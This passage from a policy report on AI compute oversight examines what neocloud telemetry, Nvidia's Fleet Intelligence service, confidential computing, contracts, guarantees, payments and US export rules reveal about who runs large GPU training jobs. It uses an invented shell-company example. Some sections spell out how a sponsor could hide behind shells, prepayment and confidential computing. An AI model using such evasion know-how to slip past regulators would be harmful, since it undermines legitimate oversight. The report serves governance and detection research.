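But the errors are unlikely to be random, because a customer's work tends to look similar from one window to the next. If certain kinds of honest work resemble training, about 30 customers might set off the alarm nearly all the time, and longer monitoring would not clear them. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments also left out inference services with many simultaneous users, which are some of a neocloud's most important honest customers, so the real error rate could be higher or lower than 3%.

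An operator can reduce false alarms by checking only large customers. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers first identify the rentals big enough to train an advanced model, then verify who those customers are and ask what they plan to do. A classifier would check the answer, and staff would follow up doubtful cases. If only five of the 1,000 honest customers rented that many GPUs, checking each of the five once would produce 0.15 false alarms on average, compared with 31 from checking all 1,000. The neocloud could then have an engineer compare each alarm with the job records and checkpoint activity.

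The operator can also make the detector more cautious about flagging training without retraining it, but the detector will then miss more training workloads. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training runs would want a sensitive setting, while a cloud company would prefer one that rarely flags its customers.

### Do the records identify a model, a developer or only a type of work?

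A neocloud can identify a type of work from GPU readings and get some idea of its scale. A classifier might also recognise a familiar model design, as in the MIT data, but neither GPU readings nor power traces are enough to tell apart two laboratories that use similar designs.

The customer chooses a job's name, and CoreWeave has no reason to check it. The name could be that of an unreleased model or just as easily "run-17". The address of a container image is more informative, because it usually begins with the address of the registry that stores the image. If that registry is private and on an AI laboratory's own web domain, the laboratory probably had a part in the work. If the registry is public or inside the neocloud, CoreWeave can learn little from the address about who wrote the software.

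A neocloud can trace user accounts to the customer that opened them. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* distinguishes its client from the people who connect to the client's services, and makes the client responsible for its own software and data. Nvidia's *Shared Responsibility Model* for its cloud partners similarly separates the operator, the tenant and the tenant's users. A neocloud therefore has no routine need to know who uses its client's services, unless the law or its own policy requires it to check.

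In the invented example, the neocloud's records would show one job running on about 3,500 GPUs for 60 days, with regular checkpoints. That is nearly conclusive evidence of a large training run, and much stronger than what the host or the lessor has. The accounts would be in the shell company's name, but the laboratory could still be identifiable from a login address, a registry address or a support conversation. Two of these together would be hard to explain unless the laboratory was involved. The sponsor has no need to use the cluster, so its name would appear only by accident.

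### What Nvidia receives

Some operators also send readings to Nvidia. Its Fleet Intelligence service collects data from GPUs in data centres and displays it to whoever enrolled them. When describing the service in December 2025, Nvidia stressed that installing the software is optional and said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported the service's general release in May. The service is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants, and Nvidia names two neoclouds, Lambda and IREN, as early users.

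The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's documentation (2026), the agent monitors the GPUs' power, temperature, clock speeds, activity, memory and errors, as well as the server's processor, disks, network use, driver versions and containers. These readings overlap heavily with the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used. If the service stored them once a second, Nvidia could in principle apply a similar detector, although the service's stated purpose is to find faults and idle machines.

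Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its state. The company has published the source code so that operators can check this, and they can also save a sample of the output to a local file to inspect. The documented categories of data do not include customers' code, training data or model weights. Nvidia separately collects anonymous fault data from everyone who uses the service and plans to use it to predict failures.

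On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the service also checks cryptographically each day that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. This check covers the chip's configuration, so it doesn't by itself prove that the power and activity readings are accurate.

The service organises its data by machine and by the account that enrolled it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says operators can view each machine's host name, assign it to a location and add tags. If the invented neocloud had enrolled its cluster, Nvidia would have data on thousands of busy GPUs under the neocloud's name. The name of the shell company or the laboratory would appear only if somebody had put it in a host name or tag.

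The guide gives a default retention period of 365 days, about four times as long as CoreWeave keeps its own metrics. An investigator who arrives six months after a run might therefore find GPU readings in the operator's Fleet Intelligence account that the neocloud's system has deleted. Operators can shorten the period or use an offline mode that writes the agent's data to local files instead.

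## What do encryption and confidential computing hide from the operator?

Encryption can keep a tenant's code, data and model weights from the companies that run its machines, but it hides little of what those companies record about the rental. Encryption at rest protects files on disks, and encryption in transit protects data crossing a network. Neither protects data in use, because a processor normally needs readable data in memory, and anyone who controls the server can read that memory too. Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate a tenant's work from the operator while the chips process it.

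The first two kinds are routine. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Google encrypts all stored customer content by default, and that Amazon has done so for new files in its main storage service since January 2023. But a provider that holds the keys can still decrypt the files. Customers of Amazon and Microsoft can keep the keys themselves, which protects the files until a training program loads them into memory.

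### How confidential computing works on Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it with Blackwell. It requires an Intel or AMD processor with similar protection. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the physical server. The operator manages virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.

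Extending this protection to the GPU takes several steps, which Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU then runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it blocks outside access to its protected memory.
2. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on a secret key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that lets two parties arrive at the same key even if somebody is listening.
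3. The GPU signs a report on its hardware, firmware and settings. The customer, or a service it trusts, compares the report with reference values from Nvidia. This is attestation.
4. If the report passes, the customer can release its secrets into the virtual machine, such as the key that decrypts its model. Programs can now use the GPU.
5. Data passes between the processor and the GPU through a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The operator can read this area but finds only encrypted data. Each message also carries a tag that reveals any tampering.
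6. At the end of the rental, the system clears the GPU and destroys the keys.

The operator can still cut the power or the network connection. The design also does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined the H100's protection in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and found it hard to assess because most of the components are proprietary. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. Confidential computing therefore shifts some of the customer's trust from the operator to Nvidia.

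### Does an attestation identify the customer?

A GPU attestation identifies a chip. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the attestation's contents, which include the GPU's model and unique ID, the driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is on, and a random number that shows the report is newly generated. The attestation has no field for the customer's name or the type of work.

The customer can send the GPU's report to Nvidia's online attestation service, get back a signed result, and show it to anyone who needs reassurance, such as a hospital about to supply medical data. The operator has no automatic right to the result, but it can run its own attestation of the hardware before the customer arrives.

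Nvidia collects the internet address behind each attestation request and the GPU's unique identity, and deletes them once it no longer needs them to run, secure or troubleshoot the service. An investigator might find an address that the tenant used, but it could just as easily belong to the neocloud's gateway. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so each machine may make only one request.

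A fuller attestation could help identify a customer account. In July 2026, engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia published a draft format for combined reports on processors and GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). The format includes the virtual machine's ID, which Microsoft could presumably match to an account. It also includes an ID for the owner of the protected environment, but software sets this value, so it doesn't prove anyone's legal identity.

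### Which records survive?

The table compares ordinary encryption with confidential computing, assuming that the customer keeps its own storage keys and the operator runs no monitoring software inside the confidential virtual machine.

| Record | Encrypted storage and connections | Confidential computing as well |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, invoices and door logs | Survive | Survive |
| Machines allocated, with dates | Survive | Survive |
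| Power and heat of racks and servers | Survive | Survive |
| Traffic volume, timing and outside addresses | Survive | Survive |
| Detailed GPU readings | Survive | Mostly lost to the operator |
| Job names and user accounts | Survive if the operator schedules the jobs | Survive if the operator schedules the jobs |
| Program output | Survives if the operator collects it | Lost, unless the program sends it out |
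| Code, data and weights | Hidden on disks and networks, readable in memory | Hidden |

Confidential computing limits the bare-metal lessor's monitoring most. In confidential mode, the GPU restricts what the BMC can learn to what Nertney and Mandakolathur call an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". Confidential mode also disables the performance counters, because somebody could use them to infer what the chip is doing, so a lessor could no longer rely on tensor-core activity to distinguish AI from other heavy computing. A neocloud would have a similar problem, because many of its readings come from the GPU's driver, which is inside the customer's virtual machine.

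Power use is much harder to hide. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with and without confidential computing and found that it did not increase power draw. In training, the GPUs drew slightly less power because they spent longer waiting for encrypted data from one another. They still alternated between computing and communicating, so the power rhythm that detectors look for should remain.

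Encryption doesn't hide the size or timing of traffic. A 14-terabyte checkpoint is still about 14 terabytes after encryption, so regular writes of that size to the neocloud's storage would suggest training. The operator can also tell that a customer is using confidential computing, because it normally has to offer suitable machines and switch on the protected mode.

In the invented example, if the whole cluster used confidential computing, the neocloud would still see a 60-day rental of about 3,500 GPUs, a steady 10-megawatt load and the addresses engineers logged in from. If the laboratory also ran its own scheduler, the neocloud would no longer see the job's name, its output or most GPU readings. It would still have good evidence of a large AI run, but fewer clues to the laboratory's identity.

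### Can it protect a run on thousands of GPUs?

Current protection works best within one server. On Hopper, eight GPUs can share one confidential virtual machine, but the NVLink connections between them are unencrypted. Nvidia says it removed that encryption to improve performance. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. A run on 3,500 GPUs would need about 440 such groups constantly exchanging results.

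In ordinary clusters, network cards can read a GPU's memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode blocks this, so data moving between GPUs in different servers has to pass through both servers' processors. They measured the encrypted link between a processor and a GPU at about 10 gigabytes (80 gigabits) a second, which is less than the average of 100 gigabits a second per GPU assumed earlier for traffic between servers in the invented hall. A newer standard could remove the detour, but the hardware and drivers for it were not yet available on their system.

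Cloud products have similar limits. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* states that its confidential GPU machines cannot form clusters for jobs that span several servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs (Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*). CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start offering it in the second half of 2026. The invented run would still span about 49 of these racks, so the network between them would also need protection.

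The slowdown within a server has fallen sharply. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that each training step on four protected GPUs took on average 8.68 times as long as without protection. For one version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, training was 41.6 times slower at first and three times slower after tuning. The slowdown arose because the GPUs had to encrypt and check many small messages, and it grew with the number of GPUs.

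Asad and Grunseid got far better results on a single server with eight B200s. The table shows how long one step took in three training jobs.

| Training job | Without protection | With protection | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

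A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text. A 13% slowdown would add almost eight days to a 60-day run. But Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did not test training across servers. The detour through the processors could make that much slower, so their percentages can't be used to estimate the slowdown of a run on 3,500 GPUs.

Confidential computing suits inference better because many models need only one server. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1–3% in well-configured systems, though unmodified software could lose 30–40%. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and the losses in its own tests ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%.

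There appears to be no public figure for how many large training runs use confidential computing. VentureBeat cites an industry survey in which 75% of organisations were adopting it, but the survey covers every kind of work, including ordinary databases. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found confidential H100s in production only at Microsoft and Google, and no cloud company offering the newer B100 in confidential mode. Given the networking limits, confidential computing is probably still rare in large training runs. A tenant that wants privacy for such a run is more likely to rent bare metal, run its own scheduler and rely on the operator's promises.

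### What do providers promise not to inspect?

A technical barrier prevents an operator from reading data, whereas a contract only forbids it and usually lists exceptions. Lu compares the terms of the three largest cloud companies. Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content without consent, except where the law or a binding government order requires disclosure. It also reserves the right to investigate suspected breaches of its acceptable-use policy. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it gives no government its encryption keys, but it answers valid subpoenas and court orders. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services and technical support.

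Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Crusoe make similar promises, with exceptions for support. None of these promises stops a provider from keeping invoices, allocation records or its own power readings.

A provider that has only promised not to look at a customer's files can still open them and hand them over if a court orders it to. If the customer holds the keys and the work runs in confidential mode, the provider can hand over only encrypted files and its own records, so the investigator has to ask the customer for the rest. Amazon also has a system that gives its staff no route to customers' data, even for maintenance. Adding a route would require new engineering, and Lu doubts that a government could lawfully order that work.

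### Usage figures and content in US law

Lu argues in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that the US Constitution would let a government require reports of usage figures much more readily than access to encrypted content. Lu bases this argument on two amendments.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a person dialled, which the telephone company recorded for its own business, but distinguished them from the conversation. Lu places purchases of computing power and usage logs in the same category as the dialled numbers. Encrypted training data is more like the conversation, and the customer has also taken steps to prevent others from reading it.

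Whether the Fourth Amendment applies to a search also depends on who decides to conduct it. Federal appeals courts have held that internet companies do not act for the government when they choose to search for images of child abuse, even though the law requires them to report what they find. By analogy, a cloud company could report a training run it already knew about. If a law made it search customers' data for dangerous models, a court might treat the company as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search.

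The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts apply a lenient test to commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a report of how much computing power a customer used and when would probably pass. An assessment of whether the customer's model could help with cyberattacks might not, because it requires judgement. Lu also argues that an order to write software that defeats a provider's own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple raised this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way before the courts resolved the question.

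Courts have not decided whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in data stored in the cloud, and they disagree about whether customers give it up by accepting a provider's terms. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create such an expectation, because it resembles translating a text into another language. However, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected location records held by phone companies, although these are not the content of anyone's calls. A court might therefore treat a monthly total of GPU hours differently from readings taken every second for a year.

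### The case for deeper verification

Lu concedes that monitoring may be less useful when regulators receive less information. Baker and colleagues make the strongest case for giving regulators more information, although they write about international agreements and do not address Lu's argument. Many rules that governments might want concern what a model can do, or which tests it passed before release. An inspector who knows only that a run used 3 × 10²⁵ operations cannot check such a rule. The inspector has to find out which model, data and code the developer used, and then test them.

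In one scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, security features in the chips, including confidential computing, would keep traces of the work for confidential analysis. The developer would declare what it ran, and the system would check the declaration without exposing the model or data. The technology that keeps the operator out could therefore also help an inspector. Baker and colleagues would limit these checks to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt most cloud customers.

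This would avoid part of Lu's objection, because the cloud company would not have to break its own encryption. Lu also favours technology that reveals only whether a user has complied with a rule. But a government would still have to require developers to take part, and that requirement could face constitutional challenges of its own. The technology is also not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip-based checks until researchers make substantial progress, and some existing chips may need replacing.

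## What do contracts, invoices and payments say about the customer?

Confidential computing can hide a tenant's work from the operator, but the operator still needs a name on the contract and somebody to pay the bill. Large GPU rentals produce a lot of paperwork because the sums are high and each company in the chain wants assurance that the next will pay. These documents are usually the best evidence of who agreed to pay for the machines. They are weaker evidence of who used them, and they contain very little about what the machines did.

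US securities law requires listed companies to publish some of their most important contracts, though they can black out prices and other sensitive details. Several of these contracts involve CoreWeave, as a tenant in other companies' buildings and as a supplier to OpenAI and Meta.

### The papers behind a large rental

Customer and operator usually start with a master agreement, which sets general terms such as liability and confidentiality. The customer then signs order forms, which specify the hardware, dates and price, so an investigator who wants to know how many GPUs a customer rented needs the order form. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal servers and names the customer as OpenAI OpCo, LLC. OpenAI's affiliates can place orders under the same terms, so an order form may carry a different name from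 the master agreement.

The neocloud also needs a lease on its halls. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes CoreWeave's lease on a building with six 25-megawatt halls. Applied Digital, which develops and leases data centres, charges rent for the contracted kilowatts whether or not CoreWeave uses them, and CoreWeave must pay all the remaining base rent if it leaves early. Rent payments therefore don't prove that any machine is running. The monthly electricity bill is better evidence because it covers what the building consumed. But CoreWeave can take over the electricity contract if the utility agrees, and the host would then stop receiving the bills.

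CoreWeave must send the host certificates of insurance before it moves in and whenever a policy comes up for renewal. The insurer probably asked who owns the equipment and what it is worth, so its file may be more informative than the certificate. Under this lease, a tenant with an investment-grade credit rating can insure itself instead, in which case there may be no insurer with such a file.

Customers also make formal statements about themselves, called warranties. OpenAI's include that it has "accurately identified itself", that it is not on US sanctions lists and that it will not pass on the service in breach of sanctions. None of these describes the models OpenAI plans to train. Export rules and chip suppliers can call for more specific declarations of end use. A false declaration may give the operator grounds for a legal claim once someone discovers that it is false.

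### Resale, monitoring and confidentiality

CoreWeave has more freedom to monitor Meta under their *Master Services Agreement* than it has to monitor OpenAI under theirs. The table compares the terms that matter most to an investigator.

| Subject | Contract with OpenAI | Contract with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the service on | No renting or reselling to others "unless mutually agreed" | No renting out or transfer without CoreWeave's written approval |
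| Usage data | CoreWeave may compile only figures about its own performance, such as uptime and capacity utilisation | CoreWeave "may monitor Customer's use of the Service" |
| Customer's files | CoreWeave may open them only where the law or an authority requires it | CoreWeave may also open them where it needs to in order to provide the service |
| Publicity | Both sides treat even the contract's existence as confidential | CoreWeave may not comment publicly on Meta or the contract |

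The ban on resale still lets OpenAI use the machines to provide services to its own customers, and training a model on a client's instructions would probably count as such a service. An outside client could therefore sponsor a training run without OpenAI breaching the contract.

The published terms also give CoreWeave no right to audit what OpenAI does with the servers, and CoreWeave has little commercial incentive to look for misuse. If OpenAI used the servers unlawfully, CoreWeave could claim compensation for the resulting lawsuits but could not end the contract for that reason.

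Both contracts allow CoreWeave to hand over information when a court or government body orders it to. CoreWeave must usually first try to warn the customer, so the customer can object. An investigator who doesn't want to alert the customer needs an order that also forbids the warning.

### Each company knows its own customer

A company normally knows the customer that signed its contract. It learns the names of that customer's own customers only if the contract requires someone to provide them, or if it finds out by accident.

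Under its lease with Applied Digital, CoreWeave has to provide a subtenant's name, address and certified accounts if it wants to sublet part of its building. Applied Digital can also ask who owns the subtenant, directly or indirectly. The lease ties this question to the tax rules for real estate investment trusts, which can lose tax benefits if they own too much of their tenants, but the answer would be just as useful to someone investigating a shell company.

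However, another clause allows CoreWeave to let customers install and run their own equipment in the halls "without the need for Landlord's consent". These customers receive a licence instead of a sublease, and the published lease does not require CoreWeave to identify them or customers who only log in over the network. The host might therefore have a full financial file on one company but not know about another that uses the same hall in much the same way.

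TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a longer chain of leases. TeraWulf is a bitcoin miner that also hosts AI hardware, including at its Lake Mariner campus in upstate New York. A company called Somerset owns the land there and leases part of it to Terawulf Brookings. Brookings sublets to Akela Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary, and Akela leases the data-centre buildings to Fluidstack, a neocloud. All four signed an agreement about one another's rights, so Somerset knows Fluidstack's name even though three contracts separate them.

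No party above Fluidstack is publicly named. The filing mentions a site access agreement between Fluidstack, or one of its affiliates, and "certain Colocation Parties". Akela, Fluidstack's landlord, is not a party to that agreement, so it may not know who all of them are. Akela did sign agreements with certain providers of property for the site, who could in some circumstances take over Fluidstack's leases. Akela must know who these providers are, but the filing doesn't name them.

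Even a complete list of customer names would be ambiguous, because "the customer" can mean three different parties. The legal customer is the company named on the contract. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls that company, perhaps through several others. The actual user is the organisation whose staff run the jobs.

CoreWeave's lease in Ellendale, North Dakota, shows how the legal tenant, its ultimate owners and the user can be different parties in an ordinary business deal. In March 2026 CoreWeave transferred its lease on one of Applied Digital's buildings there to a new subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, LLC, which is now the legal tenant, according to Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026). CoreWeave owns all of the subsidiary, and because CoreWeave is a listed company, the ultimate owners are its shareholders. The user may be another party.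 Applied Digital's *Unconditional Springing Guaranty of Payment and Performance* (2026), which CoreWeave signed in support of the lease, mentions the subsidiary's "Colocation Customer" but does not name it.

A sponsor may be none of these three. It can pay a shell company and give it instructions without owning any of its shares, so a search for beneficial owners would miss it. The OpenAI agreement defines control of a company as having more than half of the votes. The Meta agreement also counts the power to direct a company "by contract or otherwise", which could cover a sponsor that owns no shares.

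### Why money may lead past a shell company

A shell company can easily provide a name and a registration number, but not a credit history. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, 5,112 GPUs would cost about $22 million for 60 days. An operator that let an unknown company pay afterwards could lose the whole amount, so it will normally want a guarantee from a financially stronger company, a bank's promise to pay, or the money in advance. The guarantor or whoever supplied the money may be the sponsor, or may know who the sponsor is.

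Established companies routinely provide this kind of support for their own new subsidiaries. Applied Digital leases its buildings through subsidiaries, and it guaranteed the obligations of the one that signed CoreWeave's 2025 lease. When CoreWeave transferred its own lease to a subsidiary, it stopped being the tenant but gave a "springing" guarantee, which requires it to cover the rent if certain events occur. These include insolvency, a missed loan payment and the end of the Colocation Customer's contract. An investigator who had only the subsidiary's name could use this document to identify CoreWeave and MUFG, the agent bank for its equipment loan.

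A landlord that was never told who the customer was might also eventually find out through the guarantee. If a trigger occurs, CoreWeave has to explain it to the landlord and enclose any relevant agreements or correspondence. These papers could identify the customer, though the landlord might not receive them until after the customer had left.

Lenders probably know about the customer sooner. According to Applied Digital, the debt CoreWeave refinanced on two Ellendale buildings is rated A3, which is investment grade, while CoreWeave itself is rated BB, which is below it. The new subsidiary has no track record, so the better rating probably rests largely on what the unnamed customer has agreed to pay. Lenders would want to read that customer's contract before relying on it.

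The OpenAI agreement lets CoreWeave tell its institutional lenders who the customer is if they need to know and keep the information confidential. Loan terms reproduced by the financial-data company Boardroom Alpha refer to a specific order form between CoreWeave and a customer whose name is missing from the public copy. A neocloud's lenders may therefore be able to identify a large customer that the neocloud's landlord cannot.

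### Is the guarantor the sponsor?

Fluidstack's leases show that tracing a guarantee is both useful and risky. Google agreed to back Fluidstack's obligations at Lake Mariner. If Fluidstack stops paying rent or becomes insolvent, Google can either pay a termination fee or cover the overdue rent and become the tenant itself. Google's commitment rose to $3.2 billion after the project expanded, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, a notice from Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advised TeraWulf. In return, Google received rights to buy about 14% of TeraWulf.

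Bloomberg's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that Google would also guarantee $1.4 billion of a $3 billion contract between Fluidstack and another host, Cipher. Cipher owns the Barber Lake site and Fluidstack operates it, and the Texas register lists Anthropic as the occupant. The guarantee probably covers that site, in which case anyone who assumed that the guarantor was the user would have named Google instead of Anthropic.

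The guess would still have been close, because the guarantee leads to Google, and Heim and colleagues mention Google Cloud as a partner of Anthropic, the occupant. But Google also had a financial motive, since it received rights to buy shares in both hosts. A guarantor takes on a risk, whereas a sponsor decides what the run is for and usually gets the model. An investigator would need Google's agreements with Fluidstack and Anthropic to tell whether Google was a sponsor as well as a guarantor.

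A company can also pay for machines because no other customer is using them. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a deal that requires Nvidia to buy any capacity CoreWeave's customers don't use through 2032. An invoice to Nvidia for several thousand GPUs might therefore mean that Nvidia had trained a model on them, or that they had been idle.

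### When the customer pays in advance

Guarantees and lenders are most useful for tracing contracts that last for years. An operator renting to an unknown company for 60 days might ask for full payment upfront, which would leave it with no credit risk and little reason to look at the customer's accounts. Its bank would be unlikely to study such a short contract either.

The payment still has an amount, a date and a sending account. If the account belongs to another company, that company is a strong lead. The operator may not have all these details if it uses an outside payment processor, as CoreWeave does, but the processor should be able to identify the account.

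A careful sponsor would first lend or give the money to the shell company, so that the operator was paid from the shell's own account. The shell's bank would have a record of the earlier transfer. If $22 million arrived a few days before the same amount went to the operator, the shell could hardly pass it off as ordinary income. The investigator would then have to ask the sending bank, and perhaps several others in different countries. Each step can fail if a bank refuses to answer or has kept poor records of who owns the account.

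In the invented example, a prepaid rental would leave the neocloud with the shell company's registration papers, a signed order form and one bank transfer. None of these has to mention the laboratory or the sponsor.

The payment trail also fails to identify the client if the tenant is financially independent. An established contractor could rent the cluster on its own credit, train a model for a client and charge the client afterwards. The operator would need no guarantor, and the client's name would appear only in the contractor's own books. Conversely, if a start-up spends its investors' money, an investigator could trace the payment to an investment fund whose managers had never heard of the run. Investigators therefore need evidence that the party that paid also gave the instructions.

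### From GPU-hours to a limit on the run

An invoice shows more about how much computing power a customer bought than about who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power. It notes that these companies already bill by the chip-hour, and that anyone can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations.

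Suppose the neocloud's invoice is for 5,112 GPUs for 60 days, the earlier estimate for the invented hall with 140-kilowatt racks. The calculation has two steps:

GPU-hours = 5,112 × 60 × 24 = 7.36 million

Operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × operations per second × share of full speed

At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the GPUs could perform 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, or 2.3 × 10²⁵ at 35% of full speed.

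The chip figure is reasonable for an Nvidia GB200 working with 16-bit numbers. The maximum assumed in CoreWeave's job dashboard is twice as high, which fits 8-bit numbers because the chip processes them about twice as fast. The 35% is an assumption close to those in the earlier estimates for this hall. The table shows how much the answer depends on the number format and on whether the hall has 5,112 GPUs or the more realistic 3,500.

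| GPUs | Number format | Operations at full speed | Operations at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,112 | 16-bit | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 5,112 | 8-bit | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3,500 | 16-bit | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3,500 | 8-bit | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

The full-speed figures are limits on what the machines could have done in that format, and an invoice can't show whether they did any such computation. A customer that reserves GPUs normally pays for them even when they are idle, and the bill is the same whatever they run. The GPU-hour total is also ambiguous without the dates, since about 840 GPUs over a year would give the same 7.36 million.

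The limit covers only the machines on the invoice, so it would be too low for a run split between providers. Egan and Heim recognise this problem and argue that providers would have to cooperate with each other and with the government to make evasion harder.

Even so, an invoice can sometimes rule out a very large run. For example, a regulation might apply to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If the customer used 16-bit numbers, it could not have reached that threshold on these 5,112 GPUs in 60 days, however efficient its software was. With 8-bit numbers, it could have reached it only by keeping the chips at about 75% of full speed for all 60 days, more than twice the assumed rate.

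## What does the law require operators to find out about their customers?

An operator that takes payment in advance may never learn who owns its customer or where the money came from. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have filled part of this gap. It would have required cloud companies to identify each foreign customer's beneficial owners, to record the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and login IP addresses, and to keep these records for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to make the same checks. Cloud companies would also have had to tell the government if they learned that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

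The proposal covered dedicated servers as well as virtual machines, so it would have applied to bare-metal lessors and neoclouds. Operators would have had to keep the owner's name, the source of payment and the login addresses in one file. No company in the invented example has such a file. But most of the checks would have applied only to foreign customers, so a shell company with an American owner could have avoided them.

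The Commerce Department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. That order, on AI, had called for the training reports. In guidance published in May 2025, the department warned exporters of AI chips that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. It also listed warning signs, such as a customer that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US first restricted their sale to China, or a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling for the hardware. A colocation host could confirm its power and cooling more reliably than the buyer could. The guidance created no new duty to keep records, but an exporter that ignored a warning sign would find it harder to claim later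 that it had not known.

### The rule of November 2026

Export controls were designed for goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

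The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, restricts such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it applies while the public is still commenting on it.

The main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to export AI chips, to re-export them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if three conditions hold:

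- A data centre will use the chips to provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a company from a restricted country. A company counts as such if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
- The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules).
- The company that exports or transfers the chips has "knowledge" of this.

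The restricted countries are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule's text covers data centres "wherever located" that serve companies from those countries, so a data centre in Malaysia or Norway could need a licence because of one large Chinese customer. Johnson instead describes the rule as a limit on data centres inside the embargoed countries.

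The rule appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because nobody exports them. If a Chinese company rented GPUs at Denton, section 744.24 would probably not apply, although sanctions or other export rules might.

The licence requirement depends on who gets the computing power and how much, so the government doesn't have to prove that a training run took place. But the exception for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user, depends on the type of work. An operator would find this exception hard to check from telemetry, because recommender systems also need training and the detectors in earlier sections looked for training in general. A social media company could rent one cluster and use it for both recommendations and a large language model. The operator would have to rely on what the customer says, or on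 job names and support conversations.

If, after the chips arrive, a foreign data centre starts to provide computing power above the threshold to companies from restricted countries, its owner or operator, or another party that makes the transfer, must get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original export. The rule also covers servers that a foreign manufacturer builds with US chips, however small the chips' share of the server's value.

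Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Commerce Department decides each application case by case, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the date.

### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

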